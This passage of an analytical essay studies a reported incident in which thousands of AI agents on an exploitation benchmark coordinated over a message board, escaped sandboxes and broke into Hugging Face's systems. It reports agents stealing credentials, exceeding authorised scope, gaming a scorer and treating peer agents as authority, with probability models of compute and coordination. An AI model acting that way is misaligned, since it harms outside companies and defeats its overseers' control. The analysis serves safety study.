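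The agents' reasons for continuing became weaker as they gained more access. JAN183411, the agent that first ran commands on a Hugging Face machine, noted that another agent had already searched the GLM-5 material and found nothing. It hoped there were other records, and thought they could contain new ideas even if every attempt in them had failed. Another leading agent, which had the same task as PHASEONE10841 and a much larger budget, hoped that Hugging Face's machines might be serving the ExploitGym targets. It considered this unlikely but sent other agents to check. They found no connection, and the leading agent seems to have lost interest. Wijk and colleagues write that agents often had no clear idea how the attack would help them, only a broad hope of finding something interesting.

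A hope like that can still be enough. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that an agent sees a 10% chance that Hugging Face holds something useful about the scorer, a 50% chance that the agents can get to it, and a 20% chance that it would then lead to a pass. Multiplied together, these give

0.10 × 0.50 × 0.20 = 0.01

or a 1% chance of passing, which is enough for an agent that expects to fail otherwise and has λ at zero.

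If the agents get in, the 50% becomes a certainty and the chance of a pass doubles to 2%. Continuing then looks better than starting did, even though the agents have learned nothing about whether Hugging Face holds anything useful. Empty searches should lower the 10%, as they apparently did for the agent that lost interest, but each new system an agent breaks into gives it more places to search.

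No single agent had to decide on the whole attack. One asked for credentials, another found them, and a third ran the first command. Most of the rest arrived after the others had gained access, and only had to decide whether to use it.

As far as anyone has reported, the attack didn't help the agents. By 13 July they had still not found a general way to beat the scorer they imagined, and Wijk and colleagues think interest in Hugging Face faded partly because of the lack of useful results.

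### Scorer or solutions?

The best evidence on motive comes from the hour when the most agents joined the attack, around 08:00 to 09:00 on 11 July. Wijk and colleagues had AI agents read the transcripts of 100 agents that joined in that hour and label the reasons they expressed. An agent could have several labels.

| Reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, its source code, or direct access to it | 97 |
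| A solution to the task, or records of other attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent, or a division of labour | 25 |
| Resetting the target program | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

The labels for the 100 agents add up to 367, so agents had between three and four motives on average. At least 86 agents had both of the top two labels, so the table can't show which of those two motives mattered more. To find out, Wijk and colleagues had an AI agent pick each agent's main motive. It picked the scorer for around 60% of agents and solutions or other agents' records for roughly 30%.

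These numbers are rough. The investigators had no time to check the labels carefully, and they say the two leading motives were often hard to tell apart. An agent that wanted records of earlier attempts might have been looking for an answer or for clues about the scoring. The sample also covers only one hour, after the first way into Hugging Face's servers had already spread across the board. The agents that looked for credentials two days earlier may have had different reasons.

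OpenAI gave a different account in its first statement, describing the models as "hyperfocused on finding a solution for ExploitGym" and saying that they had taken test solutions from Hugging Face's production database. In its August technical report, OpenAI still said that the agents cheated by looking for solutions online. But in the summary it published the same day, it also said that most of the agents already had the correct flag and thought it wasn't enough.

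An agent that already has the flag seems to have little reason to break into a company to steal it. "Solution" could mean a worked exploit, which would be more useful because the agent could present it to the judge as its own work. Stealing one makes sense if the agent thought its task was merely difficult, but much less sense if it had concluded the task was impossible, since then there would be no exploit to steal.

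So OpenAI's account probably fits a substantial minority of the agents, and Wijk and colleagues' account fits more of them. The difference matters for the argument about narrow goals because it affects how directly the attacks served the task. Looking up the answer to a test is a familiar kind of cheating that leads straight to a pass. Most of these agents seem to have been several steps further from a pass when they attacked a company to learn how a scorer might work, so that they could make an answer they already had look honest.

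### Were the steps "locally reasonable"?

Most of these steps could fairly be called locally reasonable as means to a pass, in that they made sense to an agent that looked only at its immediate situation. Given what the agents believed, these steps had some chance of bringing them closer to passing. There were exceptions. One agent remarked of its original task that "we've diverged into swarm/auxiliary", and others volunteered for experiments that put their own runs at risk.

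The instructions named the only permitted route, and the agents understood that other routes were not allowed. One wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." Wijk and colleagues checked a sample of between 10 and 30 transcripts for this awareness. Agents often acknowledged doing something unintended, and the researchers found none that had decided the attack was part of the task.

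Another agent noted that exploiting outside infrastructure was beyond the intended scope, then added, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Neither reason amounts to permission. The task's impossibility explains why the agent could get no further by permitted means, and the other agents' attacks on Hugging Face show only that such attacks were possible.

Some agents looked to the board for permission instead. OpenAI describes one that wanted to run code on Hugging Face's systems but wrote that it shouldn't do unauthorised harm to real infrastructure. It paused, but when another agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, it treated this as authorisation and carried on. A different agent, which had obtained credentials for a cloud service, checked whether anyone on the board had told the others to hold off. Nobody had, so it considered itself free to see what the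 credentials gave access to. Neither agent had any reason to think its peers could give permission on behalf of OpenAI or Hugging Face.

A few agents refused. Wijk and colleagues describe one that worked out what the others were doing, called it malicious and decided not to take part. OpenAI quotes two that withdrew, one of which called the attack "clearly unethical" and wrote, "We won't." It also says that some agents took destructive action to stop the transfer of private data. The refusals show that agents under the same test conditions could recognise the problem and act on it, although very few did.

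More often, an agent with qualms held back from particular steps but kept taking part in the attack. One had a key that would have let it restart or delete Hugging Face's machines. It decided not to, citing the ethical risks, but kept using its stolen credentials. Another found that the hijacked application on Modal gave it access to an email account. It considered sending a polite request to the owner of a private dataset, and asked the board to approve or veto the idea. An agent named 38148c vetoed the email as social engineering (manipulating people to get access), and the agent that had proposed it obeyed. The agent that found the Hugging Face credentials and the first way into the company's servers had the same name.

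The agents ruled out sending an email in the middle of a break-in, which is odd, but it counts against the simplest version of the argument, in which they gave no weight to anything except passing. They gave some weight to not deceiving a researcher and not deleting a company's machines, and very little to keeping out of its private data. The email was also easy to give up, since the agents had other ways to get the same datasets.

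None of the agents told a human. A search of all the transcripts found only three to six agents that considered reporting what was going on. One decided it wasn't its task to report exposed credentials, and others saw no way to reach anyone and didn't look for one. Some posted warnings on the message board, which only other agents read.

The agents could be cautious when their own results were at stake. An agent called 49903 devised a way to learn about the scorer, which was to leave behind a program that would report to the board after the agent had submitted its answer. For its own submission, it prepared a more ambitious version that would also test a way of tampering with the scoring. It estimated that this would help in fewer than 5% of cases and might ruin its submission in more than 20%, so it deleted the program minutes before submitting. This was sound reasoning about how to achieve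 its goal. The agents that attacked Hugging Face knew for certain that they were outside their scope, but hardly any of them stopped because of it.

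## What does a large compute budget change?

In ExploitGym, an agent with a small budget had the same narrow goal as one that could work for days. OpenAI says the agents behind most of the incident used "an incredibly large amount of reasoning effort". An agent with a narrow goal may have no reason to stay within its scope, but it has little chance to leave that scope if its budget soon runs out.

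### Three kinds of compute

People use "compute" for three quantities that affect an agent's search differently. Training compute is what a developer uses to build a model, and inference compute is what one agent uses as it works. The third is the total inference compute of all the agents a developer runs, which grows when more of them run in parallel, even though no single agent gets more.

Training compute largely determines which ideas occur to an agent and how well it can carry them out. An agent that can't write an exploit won't break into a server however long it tries. But the July attack doesn't seem to have needed an unusually capable model. The internal research model was similar in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, and *Brief notes on the OpenAI/Hugging Face incident* argues that the hack required no jump in ability beyond GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Mythos 5. Most of the attacking agents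 ran on the internal model, but OpenAI may have launched more agents on it, so that alone doesn't show the model was more inclined to attack.

More capable models don't seem to cheat more often, either. *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), describes hacking tests in which every model tried to cheat at least some of the time. The cheating rate showed no clear trend with capability, and AISI thinks it depends heavily on how a developer trains the model.

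More inference compute lets a single agent take its search further. With ten times the ordinary budget, an agent can follow a lead through many steps and build on what it learns. OpenAI gave some agents far more reasoning than its products allow. Running more agents increases the number of separate searches instead. Ten agents with ordinary budgets each start from the beginning, but they may start in different directions.

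### A stuck agent with time left

OpenAI traces the earliest attempt on its package store to 8 May. An agent in training had to fill in a spreadsheet using files on Google Drive, but it couldn't get them because it had no internet access. OpenAI hadn't meant to make the task impossible. After looking for a solution for a long time, the agent tried to get online through the store, one of the few tools it had, but failed. No other agent had suggested this, since agents only began leaving each other notes on message boards four days later.

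An agent may behave like this without any preference for cheating. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that an agent is initially 65% sure its task is solvable. If it is, each hour of permitted work has a 20% chance of solving it. An hour of attempts outside the scope has a 1% chance of leading to a pass, and the agent gives no weight to outside harm. Each failed hour of permitted work is evidence that the task is impossible, so continuing that work looks less and less worthwhile.

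| Hours of permitted work without success | Chance that the task is solvable | Chance that another permitted hour leads to a pass | Chance that an hour outside the scope leads to a pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 65% | 13% | 1% |
| 8 | 24% | 4.8% | 1% |
| 16 | 5.0% | 0.99% | 1% |
| 24 | 0.9% | 0.17% | 1% |

After 16 hours, unlikely attempts outside the agent's scope become the better choice. An agent with a 12-hour budget would never leave its scope, and anyone watching it might conclude that it respected the rules. With three days, the same agent could spend most of its time outside the scope, with about a 43% chance of passing that way.

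In the example, fewer than 3% of the agents with solvable tasks would still be stuck after 16 hours, compared with all of those with impossible tasks. So about 95% of the agents that left their scope would have impossible tasks, even though only 35% of the tasks were impossible.

Real agents are less orderly. PHASEONE10841, the agent that started the main board, was looking for a way around its task before it had concluded that the task was impossible. An agent can check a forbidden route early because a quick look takes little compute. Running out of permitted ideas is therefore a better explanation of where most of a stuck agent's effort eventually goes than of the order in which it tries things.

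The argument also depends on λ, the weight that an agent gives to outside harm. With the earlier penalty of 0.05 for leaving its scope, the agent would never make an attempt with a 1% chance of success, however many hours it had left. But extra time could still weaken this restraint, because an agent that keeps looking is more likely to find an opportunity good enough to outweigh the penalty.

### How many of the tasks were impossible?

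*Brief notes on the OpenAI/Hugging Face incident* reports that ExploitGym's creators estimated, in an email, that 30% to 40% of the benchmark's tasks are impossible. A task can be impossible because its flaw can crash a program but can't give an attacker control of it. The estimate applies to the benchmark's standard configuration, in which the usual security protections are off. More of the tasks would probably be impossible with them on. The post's author didn't know which configuration OpenAI had used.

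OpenAI's count of 198 unsolved tasks leaves out impossible tasks that a model passed by another route, but it may include some that are solvable but very hard. It seems to leave out more impossible tasks than it includes solvable ones. If the creators are right that between 269 and 359 of the 898 tasks are impossible, OpenAI's models must have produced correct flags for at least 71 tasks that nobody can solve in the intended way.

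Unsolved tasks made up 93% of those that agents discussed on the board, so the agents discussed at most about 15 of the 700 tasks that some model had solved before. An unsolved task was more than forty times as likely to come up as one of these 700.

This is strong evidence that the activity on the board came from stuck agents, but weaker evidence that being stuck made agents more willing to cheat. Agents with easier tasks tended to submit their answers and stop running, and some of them might have joined the board just as readily if they had still been running when it became busy.

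### Many agents and a rare find

Running more agents makes it more likely that one of them will find something unusual, such as a working password or an unknown flaw. Suppose each agent has a chance p of making such a find, and n agents search independently. The chance that they all miss it is (1 − p)^n, so the chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)^n

If each agent has a 1 in 10,000 chance of finding something, the chance that at least one does is about 1% with 100 agents, 11% with 1,200 and 86% with 20,000. OpenAI had tens of thousands of agents running, so an event its staff would never expect in a single run could be likely across the whole experiment.

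The same arithmetic applies to refusals. If 99.9% of agents would refuse to use a stranger's password, about 20 out of 20,000 would use it. A safety test of a few hundred agents could easily miss this behavior.

The formula assumes that the agents succeed or fail independently, which is doubtful for copies of the same model working on similar tasks. Suppose there is only a 10% chance that the model can come up with the idea needed for a find, and that if it can, each agent has a 1 in 1,000 chance of success. The average chance per agent is still 1 in 10,000. But the chance that at least one of 20,000 agents succeeds is now only about 10%, because there is a 90% chance that they all lack the idea and fail together.

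Some of the important discoveries in July weren't rare. OpenAI reports that on 9 July two agents separately took control of the virtual machine that ran their sandbox. Wijk and colleagues found that PHASEONE10841 started the main board without knowing that other agents had set up a different board about five hours earlier. When separate agents keep making the same discovery, running fewer agents would probably delay that discovery rather than prevent it.

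More agents also make more noise, such as the traffic that brought down the package store on 4 July. The chance that at least one agent sets off an alarm grows by the same formula, but an alarm protects other companies only if somebody stops the run in response.

Parallel search is also much less effective when an attack needs several discoveries in a row. If an attack needs three separate discoveries, each with a 1 in 100 chance, an agent working alone has a 1 in a million chance of completing it. If 20,000 agents work without sharing their discoveries, the chance that at least one completes the attack is still only about 2%.

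### Choosing among more options

More compute lets an AI system generate more options, and a person or program then has to choose among them. The choice usually relies on a proxy, a measurable stand-in for what the designers want. In best-of-n selection, for example, a developer has a model produce n answers to a question and keeps the one with the highest score on the proxy.

Suppose honest answers to a question score up to 90 points, while one answer in a thousand exploits a mistake in the scorer and gets 100. If the developer keeps the best of 10 answers, the chance that it is a cheat is 1%. With the best of 1,000 the chance is 63%, and with the best of 5,000 it is more than 99%. Choosing from more answers makes a cheat the usual result, even though the model is no more likely to cheat on any one answer.

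Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton studied this effect in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), using much weaker language models than today's. They treated one large scoring model as the true standard, trained smaller models to imitate it, and used the smaller models to select answers. As they selected from more candidates, the chosen answers at first improved by the true standard and then got worse, even though the smaller models' scores kept rising.

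Another way to use extra compute is to average many answers, but this doesn't solve the problem. In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) averaged up to 32 of a model's answers to the same science question. The random part of the model's error shrank in proportion to the number of answers, but the systematic part, which all the answers share, stayed the same.

ExploitGym is graded pass or fail, so a cheat can't score higher than an honest solution. If honest solutions are ten times as common as cheats on a task, they make up ten out of every eleven passes, whether a hundred agents try it or a hundred thousand. But if a task is impossible to solve honestly, any pass that extra search finds is a cheat.

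Selection also happens within a single agent, when it chooses which idea to pursue. Suppose each of an agent's ideas has a 3% chance of success, but its estimates are typically off by about one percentage point. The highest of ten estimates will be about 4.5% on average, and the highest of a hundred will be about 5.5%. Statisticians call this the optimiser's curse. An agent that thinks for longer can consider more ideas and so become more hopeful about its favourite, even though its ideas are no better. This may partly explain why well-resourced agents pursued such unlikely leads at Hugging Face, but nobody has tested it.

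### Did extra effort cause the attack?

OpenAI found that agents with higher reasoning effort were more likely to use the message board. It also found that an agent's chance of taking part in the board and the Hugging Face exploits could rise with the difficulty of its task and the number of reasoning tokens. According to OpenAI, agents rarely gave up on a task and often turned to more out-of-bounds methods over time.

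Extra effort may lead stuck agents to go outside their scope, but this pattern could also arise because agents that run for longer have more time to come across the board. If every agent had a 1% chance per hour of noticing it, about 5% of agents would find it in a five-hour run and just over half would in a three-day run. Participation would then rise steeply with effort even if effort didn't affect what the agents were willing to do.

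The timing makes this explanation more plausible. The board started on 8 July and was busiest on 11 July, so a long run was more likely to overlap with its busiest period. Once agents were on the board, differences in budget may not have mattered much. Nearly all the established users joined the attack, and Wijk and colleagues found that agents that discovered the board during the attack joined in very quickly. If newcomers needed little time to join, much of the effect of a long run may have come from giving agents more time to find the board.

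Either explanation gives a company reason to be cautious about how long it lets agents run, but the two suggest different remedies. If long runs are dangerous mainly because agents find each other, closing the channel between them removes most of the danger. But an isolated agent with a large budget is still a risk if effort itself pushes stuck agents towards forbidden methods.

The spreadsheet agent and a case at AISI both suggest that this second risk is real. At AISI, a set-up mistake had made a hacking test impossible to solve. The model kept trying to cheat, and even ran code on an outside internet service to try to get into AISI's testing systems, which set off a security alert. AISI reports no damage, but says the attempt could have worked against less secure systems. Neither case required many agents. However, two cases can't show how often a stuck agent behaves this way, especially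 since both came to light because the agent did something striking.

A better test would give the same model the same tasks, assign compute budgets at random and run each agent in isolation. Researchers could then compare how often agents left their scope per hour of work, rather than how many had done so by the end. If larger budgets matter only because they give agents more time, the hourly rate should stay flat. If agents turn to forbidden methods as they run out of permitted ideas, the rate should rise, especially on the impossible tasks.

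More reasoning could also make an agent more careful by giving it more chances to notice that it is about to break a rule. AISI found cases where models considered whether an action would be cheating and then held back, and others where they went ahead anyway. The July attack had already shown that noticing a rule isn't always enough to stop an agent from breaking it.

### Does longer reasoning make agents less coherent?

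The argument so far assumes that an agent with more time uses it to pursue its goal. Hägele and colleagues give a reason for doubt. They divided the errors of AI models into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is the consistent part of a model's error, as when it gives the same wrong answer to a question every time. Variance is the inconsistent part, as when it gives a different wrong answer on each attempt. The researchers call the share of error that comes from variance "error-incoherence". An agent that steadily pursues the wrong goal should score low on this measure.

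Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family on science and general knowledge questions, software repairs and questions about AI safety, usually with at least 30 attempts at each. The longer the models reasoned or acted, the more incoherent their errors became. Question difficulty doesn't fully explain this, because longer attempts at the same question were also more incoherent than shorter ones, though about equally accurate. The researchers expect the failures of advanced AI to look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a wrong goal.

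When the researchers told models to reason for longer on the science questions, however, accuracy improved and incoherence fell slightly in every model except Sonnet 4. So an unusually long attempt may be partly a sign that the model is already stuck, whereas a larger budget may help it catch its mistakes. Similarly, the number of tokens an agent used in OpenAI's data may reflect how badly it was stuck, so the budget OpenAI gave it is better evidence of what extra compute does.

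Parts of the July attack look incoherent. Agents drifted away from their tasks, got in each other's way and chased leads they thought unlikely. But hundreds of them also spent days trying to fool the same imagined scorer, which is hard to describe as random error. Hägele and colleagues worry that consistent error like this will come to dominate as models improve if the scoring doesn't reward roughly the right thing. They believed that the scoring in their own experiments did. ExploitGym combined impossible tasks with a scorer that accepted any correct flag, so it was much closer to the case they worry about than to the ones they tested.

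Incoherence doesn't necessarily make a large group of agents safer, either. Averaging removes random variation, but nobody averaged the actions of the agents in July, so a strange idea that occurred to one agent in 10,000 could still lead to a break-in. Hägele and colleagues point out that averaging is impractical for agents acting in the world, because their actions often can't be undone. Variation even helps when many agents search in parallel for something rare, because if they all behaved the same way, one agent's failure would mean they all failed.

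### A simulation of the risk

Ozer, Erenay and Berber (2026), in *Reward Hacking and Agent Containment Failure*, tried to estimate the probability of this kind of incident with a Monte Carlo simulation, which runs a model many times with randomly drawn inputs and counts the outcomes. In their model, an incident requires five steps: the agent chooses a forbidden shortcut, escapes its sandbox, gets usable access to something, keeps that access long enough to act, and avoids detection. The probability of an incident is the product of the probabilities of the five steps.

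The chance of each step depends on a weighted sum of inputs between 0 and 1. For the first step, the sum is

−3.0 + 1.7 × capability + 1.3 × reward pressure + 1.1 × task difficulty

and a standard formula, the logistic function, turns it into a probability. With 100,000 runs for each set of controls, weak controls led to an incident in 2.5% of runs. Strong network isolation alone reduced this to 1.9%, strong monitoring alone to 1.1%, and strong controls of all four kinds (isolation, credentials, monitoring and authorisation) to 0.3%.

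Ozer and colleagues say that the weights are their own judgements and that the percentages don't predict real incidents. They put more trust in the comparisons, but those also follow largely from their assumptions. Capability had the strongest link with incidents, which is unsurprising because it raises the chance of four of the five steps. The combination of controls worked best because every control lowers the chance of at least one step, and the combination strengthens every control. The researchers repeated the simulation 300 times, changing each weight at random by up to 25%, and got the same order every time. But a change of that size can't make a helpful control harmful, so the order was unlikely to change.

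In the simulation, task difficulty affects only the first step, and only modestly. With the other inputs at average values, moving from the easiest possible task to the hardest roughly doubles the chance of a forbidden shortcut, from 23% to 48%. In July, by contrast, agents were more than forty times as likely to discuss an unsolved task as a solved one. These figures measure different things, but the gap suggests that the simulation may understate the importance of impossible tasks. It has no input for how long an agent can work, so it can't represent an agent that tries the permitted routes for a day before turning to forbidden ones.

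The simulation also has no input for the number of agents. Strong controls of all four kinds reduce the risk by 88%, to 0.3% per run. If each run stood for one independent agent, a thousand agents would still have a 95% chance of causing at least one incident. That figure is probably too high even under the simulation's assumptions, because agents in the same experiment share the same controls and tend to succeed or fail together. The simulation also assumes that agents work alone and can't share what they find.

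## What does a channel between agents add?

An isolated agent has to make every discovery its plan requires itself. If agents can share what they find, only one of them has to make each discovery. This makes a large difference to attacks that take several steps.

### Pooling rare finds

Suppose an attack needs two finds, such as a working password and a flaw in a server, and each agent has a 1 in 1,000 chance of making each one. An agent working alone has a 1 in a million chance of making both. If n agents share their finds, any of them can make the first and any of them can make the second. With p as the chance that one agent makes a given find, the chance that the group has both is

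(1 − (1 − p)^n)²

| Agents | Chance that an isolated agent completes the attack | Chance if the agents pool their finds |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.01% | 0.9% |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 40% |
| 3,000 | 0.3% | 90% |

While success is still unlikely, doubling the number of agents doubles the chance of an attack if they are isolated and roughly quadruples it if they share discoveries. The gap grows with the number of steps in the attack. In the earlier example of an attack that needs three discoveries, 20,000 agents had about a 2% chance of completing it in isolation, but would almost certainly succeed if they pooled their discoveries.

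The channel also determines how many agents can attack. If agents share everything, a success gives all of them access, whereas an isolated agent gains access only for itself.

A single agent, 38148c, made two of the most important finds in July, so the finds were less evenly spread than the example assumes. Graber (2026), in *Mean Field Games as a Tool for AI Safety*, a mathematical analysis of the incident, divides the agents into about a dozen that made the breakthroughs, around a hundred that reproduced and packaged them, and roughly 700 that used the results. The board's main effect may therefore have been to give hundreds of agents the work of a few, rather than to combine many agents' lucky finds.

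### From a request for help to a workforce

The main board began with PHASEONE10841's request for help and grew to more than 50 agents in three hours and 76 in six. The agents came across the messages while searching the package store, without anyone recruiting them. PHASEONE10841 didn't understand its own part in this and thought many agents had discovered messaging at the same time.

About ten hours after the board began, a new agent introduced itself. It had the same task as PHASEONE10841 and a much larger remaining budget, so PHASEONE10841 decided that the newcomer could take over the research and sent it a file of notes. The newcomer saw that PHASEONE10841 had already inspected one piece of source code, so it removed that item from its own list.

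Without a channel, what an agent has learned is lost when its run ends. The handover let a project continue after the run that began it. This makes a limit on each agent's running time less of a safeguard, because a series of agents with short runs can do a long piece of work if each one leaves good notes.

The successor decided to delegate rather than, in its words, "own everything", so it divided up the work of getting past the judge the agents imagined. Wijk and colleagues estimate that it sent about 20% of all assignments on the board on 9 July, falling to about 5% by 11 July, when other coordinators were running the attack on Hugging Face. Agents that took on its assignments often passed parts of them to others. Of 30 agents chosen at random, nine had received work traceable to the successor.

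The agents also developed rules for sharing equipment. An agent could declare itself the owner of something, post HOLD to ask others to leave it alone, or post VETO to block a plan. In one case, a shared file disappeared while its owner was silent. A teammate had a copy but was reluctant to restore it because only the owner was supposed to write there. The teammate looked up how long another agent had waited in a similar situation, announced a countdown, and restored the file when nobody objected. The owner later thanked the teammate.

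At other times the rules had little effect. One agent allowed about 40 seconds for vetoes, received none and went ahead. Another complained that somebody had overwritten its work despite its HOLD. On 13 July, after one agent accidentally impersonated another, agents began signing messages cryptographically, and at least 19 published keys for checking the signatures. A signature could show that two messages came from the same agent, but not that the agent had any right to give orders.

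The channel also changed what the agents worked on. An exploit for one program is usually no use to an agent attacking a different one, but a way to fool the scorer would help all of them. The agents therefore put much of their effort into general tools, including better internet access and ways to share files. Such work can look worthwhile to the group even if it is unlikely to help the agent doing it.

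### Giving up a run for the group

In the decision rule used so far, an agent counts only its own chance of passing. Many agents on the board behaved as if other agents' chances mattered too.

The clearest examples of what a channel adds are the experiments with agent 49903's program for reporting on the scorer. The program reported only after a run ended, so the agent that left it behind would never see the result, and a fault in the program could make that agent fail its task. The successor to PHASEONE10841 appointed recruiters to find agents with little budget left and persuade them to try the program.

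The attempts on 10 July seem to have failed. Early the next day the recruiters found another volunteer, and several agents helped it prepare. After it submitted its answer, its program sent back the beginning of the command that ran the scorer. An isolated agent could not have learned this in the same way, however large its budget, because it would have had no other agent to send the result to.

Other experiments were more likely to ruin a run. Volunteers tried to take down their own targets to test whether they could swap them for easier ones, and they had no way to get the originals back if the swap failed. One coordinator told a volunteer to go ahead only if it accepted "permadeath". An agent called KAM1196A promised to take part in one of these tests, then tried to put it off for two hours. Another agent pressed it to keep its word, arguing that KAM1196A had no score to lose because it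 had already seen its computed flag, and that the result would save hundreds of others. KAM1196A was inclined to keep its remaining budget, but it decided that fairness and the value to others mattered more. Wijk and colleagues could not confirm that it went through with the test.

Even a slight concern for other agents could lead to choices like these. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that an experiment lowers the volunteer's chance of passing by 2 percentage points but raises the chance of each of 500 other agents by 1 point. If the volunteer cares about another agent's pass only 1% as much as its own, the benefit is

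500 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.05

which is more than the 0.02 it gives up. The recruiters' argument works on the other side of the comparison, by persuading the volunteer that it has almost nothing to give up.

That argument makes some of the sacrifices look less generous. One agent with a very large remaining budget agreed to end its run early after reasoning, "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational." And 49903 had called off its own riskier experiment. But agents also shared exploits and tools that had no clear benefit for their own tasks. Wijk and colleagues found few explicit trades and noticed no free-riding, in which an agent leaves the general work to others and gets them to help with its own task. OpenAI had trained the internal model to work with other agents, which may partly explain this cooperation.

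The agents' goals were therefore less narrow than what the scorer measured. The agents cared about other agents, but very little about Hugging Face. Caring about more than their own scores made the attack easier in this case, because their concern went mainly to others doing the same thing.

### Wasted effort and false theories

A channel spreads mistakes as well as discoveries. The agents' working environments sometimes restarted without warning, and agents on the board wanted to know why, since a restart might reload a target or erase part of an agent's record. One agent volunteered to force a restart and never came back, and the others posted warnings not to copy it. Agents then blamed memory shortages, until several reported restarts without one. Another agent predicted the next wave of restarts from very little evidence and was wrong. A later forecast led some agents to rush their experiments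 before a wave that didn't arrive when predicted.

Wijk and colleagues think it plausible that the project to swap targets was also unfounded, because the system might never have fetched targets from the package store. Agents built easier versions of many target programs and placed them there, but never got the store to deliver one in place of the original. Most importantly, the board kept hundreds of agents trying to fool a judge that didn't exist.

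Wijk and colleagues say it is hard to tell how much the coordination helped the agents and how much it distracted them. They also worry that their AI readers made the teamwork sound more impressive than it was. They are more confident that some experiments would have been impossible for an agent working alone.

Sharing credentials and working methods through the channel clearly gave more agents access to Hugging Face, even though the agents failed to beat the scorer they imagined and most may have gained nothing from the access. Coordination can therefore make an attack worse for the target company even when it wastes the agents' time.

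### Treating other agents as an authority

Like the agents that cited "peers doing it" or waited for a "GO", others looked to the board for permission. One that was asked to give up its run reasoned, "We should obey collective." Another cited a signed message as authorisation, apparently without checking the signature. An agent that found a private key in some logs called for urgent containment, but only on the board.

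Agreement among these agents was also weaker evidence than it looked. Most of them ran on the same model, had similar tasks and were reading the same messages. If agents running on that model tend to misjudge what they are allowed to do when a task is impossible, a hundred of them may all make the same mistake, and each may take the others' agreement as confirmation.

Agents can also use a channel to restrain each other. The agent that wanted to email a researcher dropped the idea when 38148c vetoed it. Graber cites an experiment by Paglieri and colleagues in which a way to cheat a grading system spread through infrastructure shared by a hundred agents, but agents that weren't cheating audited the others. On the July board, though, objections usually changed a detail of the attack rather than stopping it.

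### An experiment with and without a board

The July records can't show what the same agents would have done without a channel. Wang, Alam and colleagues (2026) investigated a small part of this question in *Replication of Agentic Security Events*. (ExploitGym, whose first author is also called Wang, is by a different team.) Their system, ROGUE-AI, uses AI agents to turn public incident reports into offline experiments.

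Each experiment has a version with the feature that the report blames, called the hazard, and a matched control that is meant to differ only in lacking it. The researchers run agents in both and estimate

τ = Pr(harm | hazard present) − Pr(harm | hazard absent)

For example, a coding agent made by Replit deleted a customer's live database in 2025. According to the report, this happened because development work shared that database with the live site. In the rebuilt incident, running the software's tests wipes the live database, while in the control the tests use a temporary one. A program checks the final state of the database, so the result doesn't depend on what the agent says it did.

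Across 108 of these experiments, five current models caused harm in 18% to 33% of sessions with the hazard and in at most 1% of control sessions. The researchers also report that they reproduced the harm in 89% of the experiments, but this includes 39 of the 51 experiments in which the five models had caused no harm. In those 39, the researchers reproduced the harm by using older or weaker models or by adjusting the set-up.

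For the Hugging Face incident, they ran 70 agents on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model, in separate containers on an offline network. Half of the agents couldn't finish their task because they didn't have their decryption key. According to a note in their workspace, it had gone to another agent by mistake. A line in the configuration listed a shared message board, and no rule forbade using it. In the control, the same line listed a read-only mirror instead, but the board was still running.

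With the board listed, all 35 agents without a key read other agents' posts, and 11 of them posted a request for their key. The first request came 62 seconds after the first agent started. With the mirror listed, none of the 70 agents posted.

If the configuration line made no difference, the chance that all 11 agents that posted would be in the group with the board, out of two groups of 70, is about 3 in 10,000 (one-sided Fisher's exact test, p = 3 × 10⁻⁴). The test treats the agents as independent, but agents that read the same board can copy each other, which makes the evidence somewhat weaker.

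In another run, with 100 agents, a rule forbade messaging other workers, but 39 of the 50 agents without a key posted anyway. That rate is higher than in the run without the rule, but the two aren't comparable because the instructions also included a sentence about scoring that the first run lacked. The result does show that a written rule can fail to keep stuck agents off a channel.

The later steps didn't reproduce. Across the runs, 233 agents held another agent's key, but none of them opened the board, so the agents never exchanged keys. Agents can pool their finds only if those with something useful also read the board. This was less of a problem in July, because the agents making the discoveries were using the board too. Wang and colleagues did not rebuild the escape from the sandbox, which depended on flaws in OpenAI's own systems, and their agents had no outside company to attack.

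The experiment also made the channel easier to find. Its agents had a configuration file that listed a board, whereas OpenAI's agents worked out for themselves that they could leave messages in a package store. Asking for a misdirected key is also fairly innocent. The experiment is therefore good evidence that stuck agents, including agents on a model that OpenAI didn't train, will ask each other for help when they see a way to do it, but not that they will go on to attack someone.

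### A tipping point in belief

Participation in the July attack jumped once one approach worked. For about 32 hours, until late on 10 July, about 22% of the agents on the board were taking part, mostly before any of them had found a way into Hugging Face's servers. In the four hours after 38148c found one, the number of agents joining per hour rose from 8 to 38, 74 and then 100. By that evening, more than 90% were taking part.

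Graber argues that this could have happened without the agents following each other, even though it resembles a bank run, in which people withdraw their money because others do. His model is a mean field game, a way to study very large groups in which each member responds to the state of the whole group instead of to particular individuals.

The players are the agents on the board, all of which have seen their computed flag. Each one decides when to attack, if ever, and can't take the decision back. A pass is worth 1, and π is the probability the agent assigns to the scorer checking how it got the flag. An agent that doesn't attack passes with probability 1 − π, since its flag is correct and fails only if the scorer checks.

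Attacking offers a chance to fix the record so that the flag looks honest. An attacker manages this for itself at a rate ψ (psi). The group may also find a method that works for everyone, and the agent gives some weight to that benefit. Graber writes this part as εaM, where M is the share of all the agents that are currently on the board, a is the rate at which attackers find a shared method, and ε is the weight on the collective benefit. A fix is valuable only if the scorer checks, so the gain is multiplied by π. The attacker also expects to be shut down and score zero at a rate η (eta), which costs it a pass only if the scorer wouldn't have checked. At any moment, attacking is worthwhile if

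π(ψ + εaM) > (1 − π)η

Rearranging this with M at its peak gives the tipping point:

π** = η / (η + ψ + εaM)

No agent attacks if every agent's belief about the scorer is at or below π**, so the tipping point is a level of belief rather than a number of attackers.

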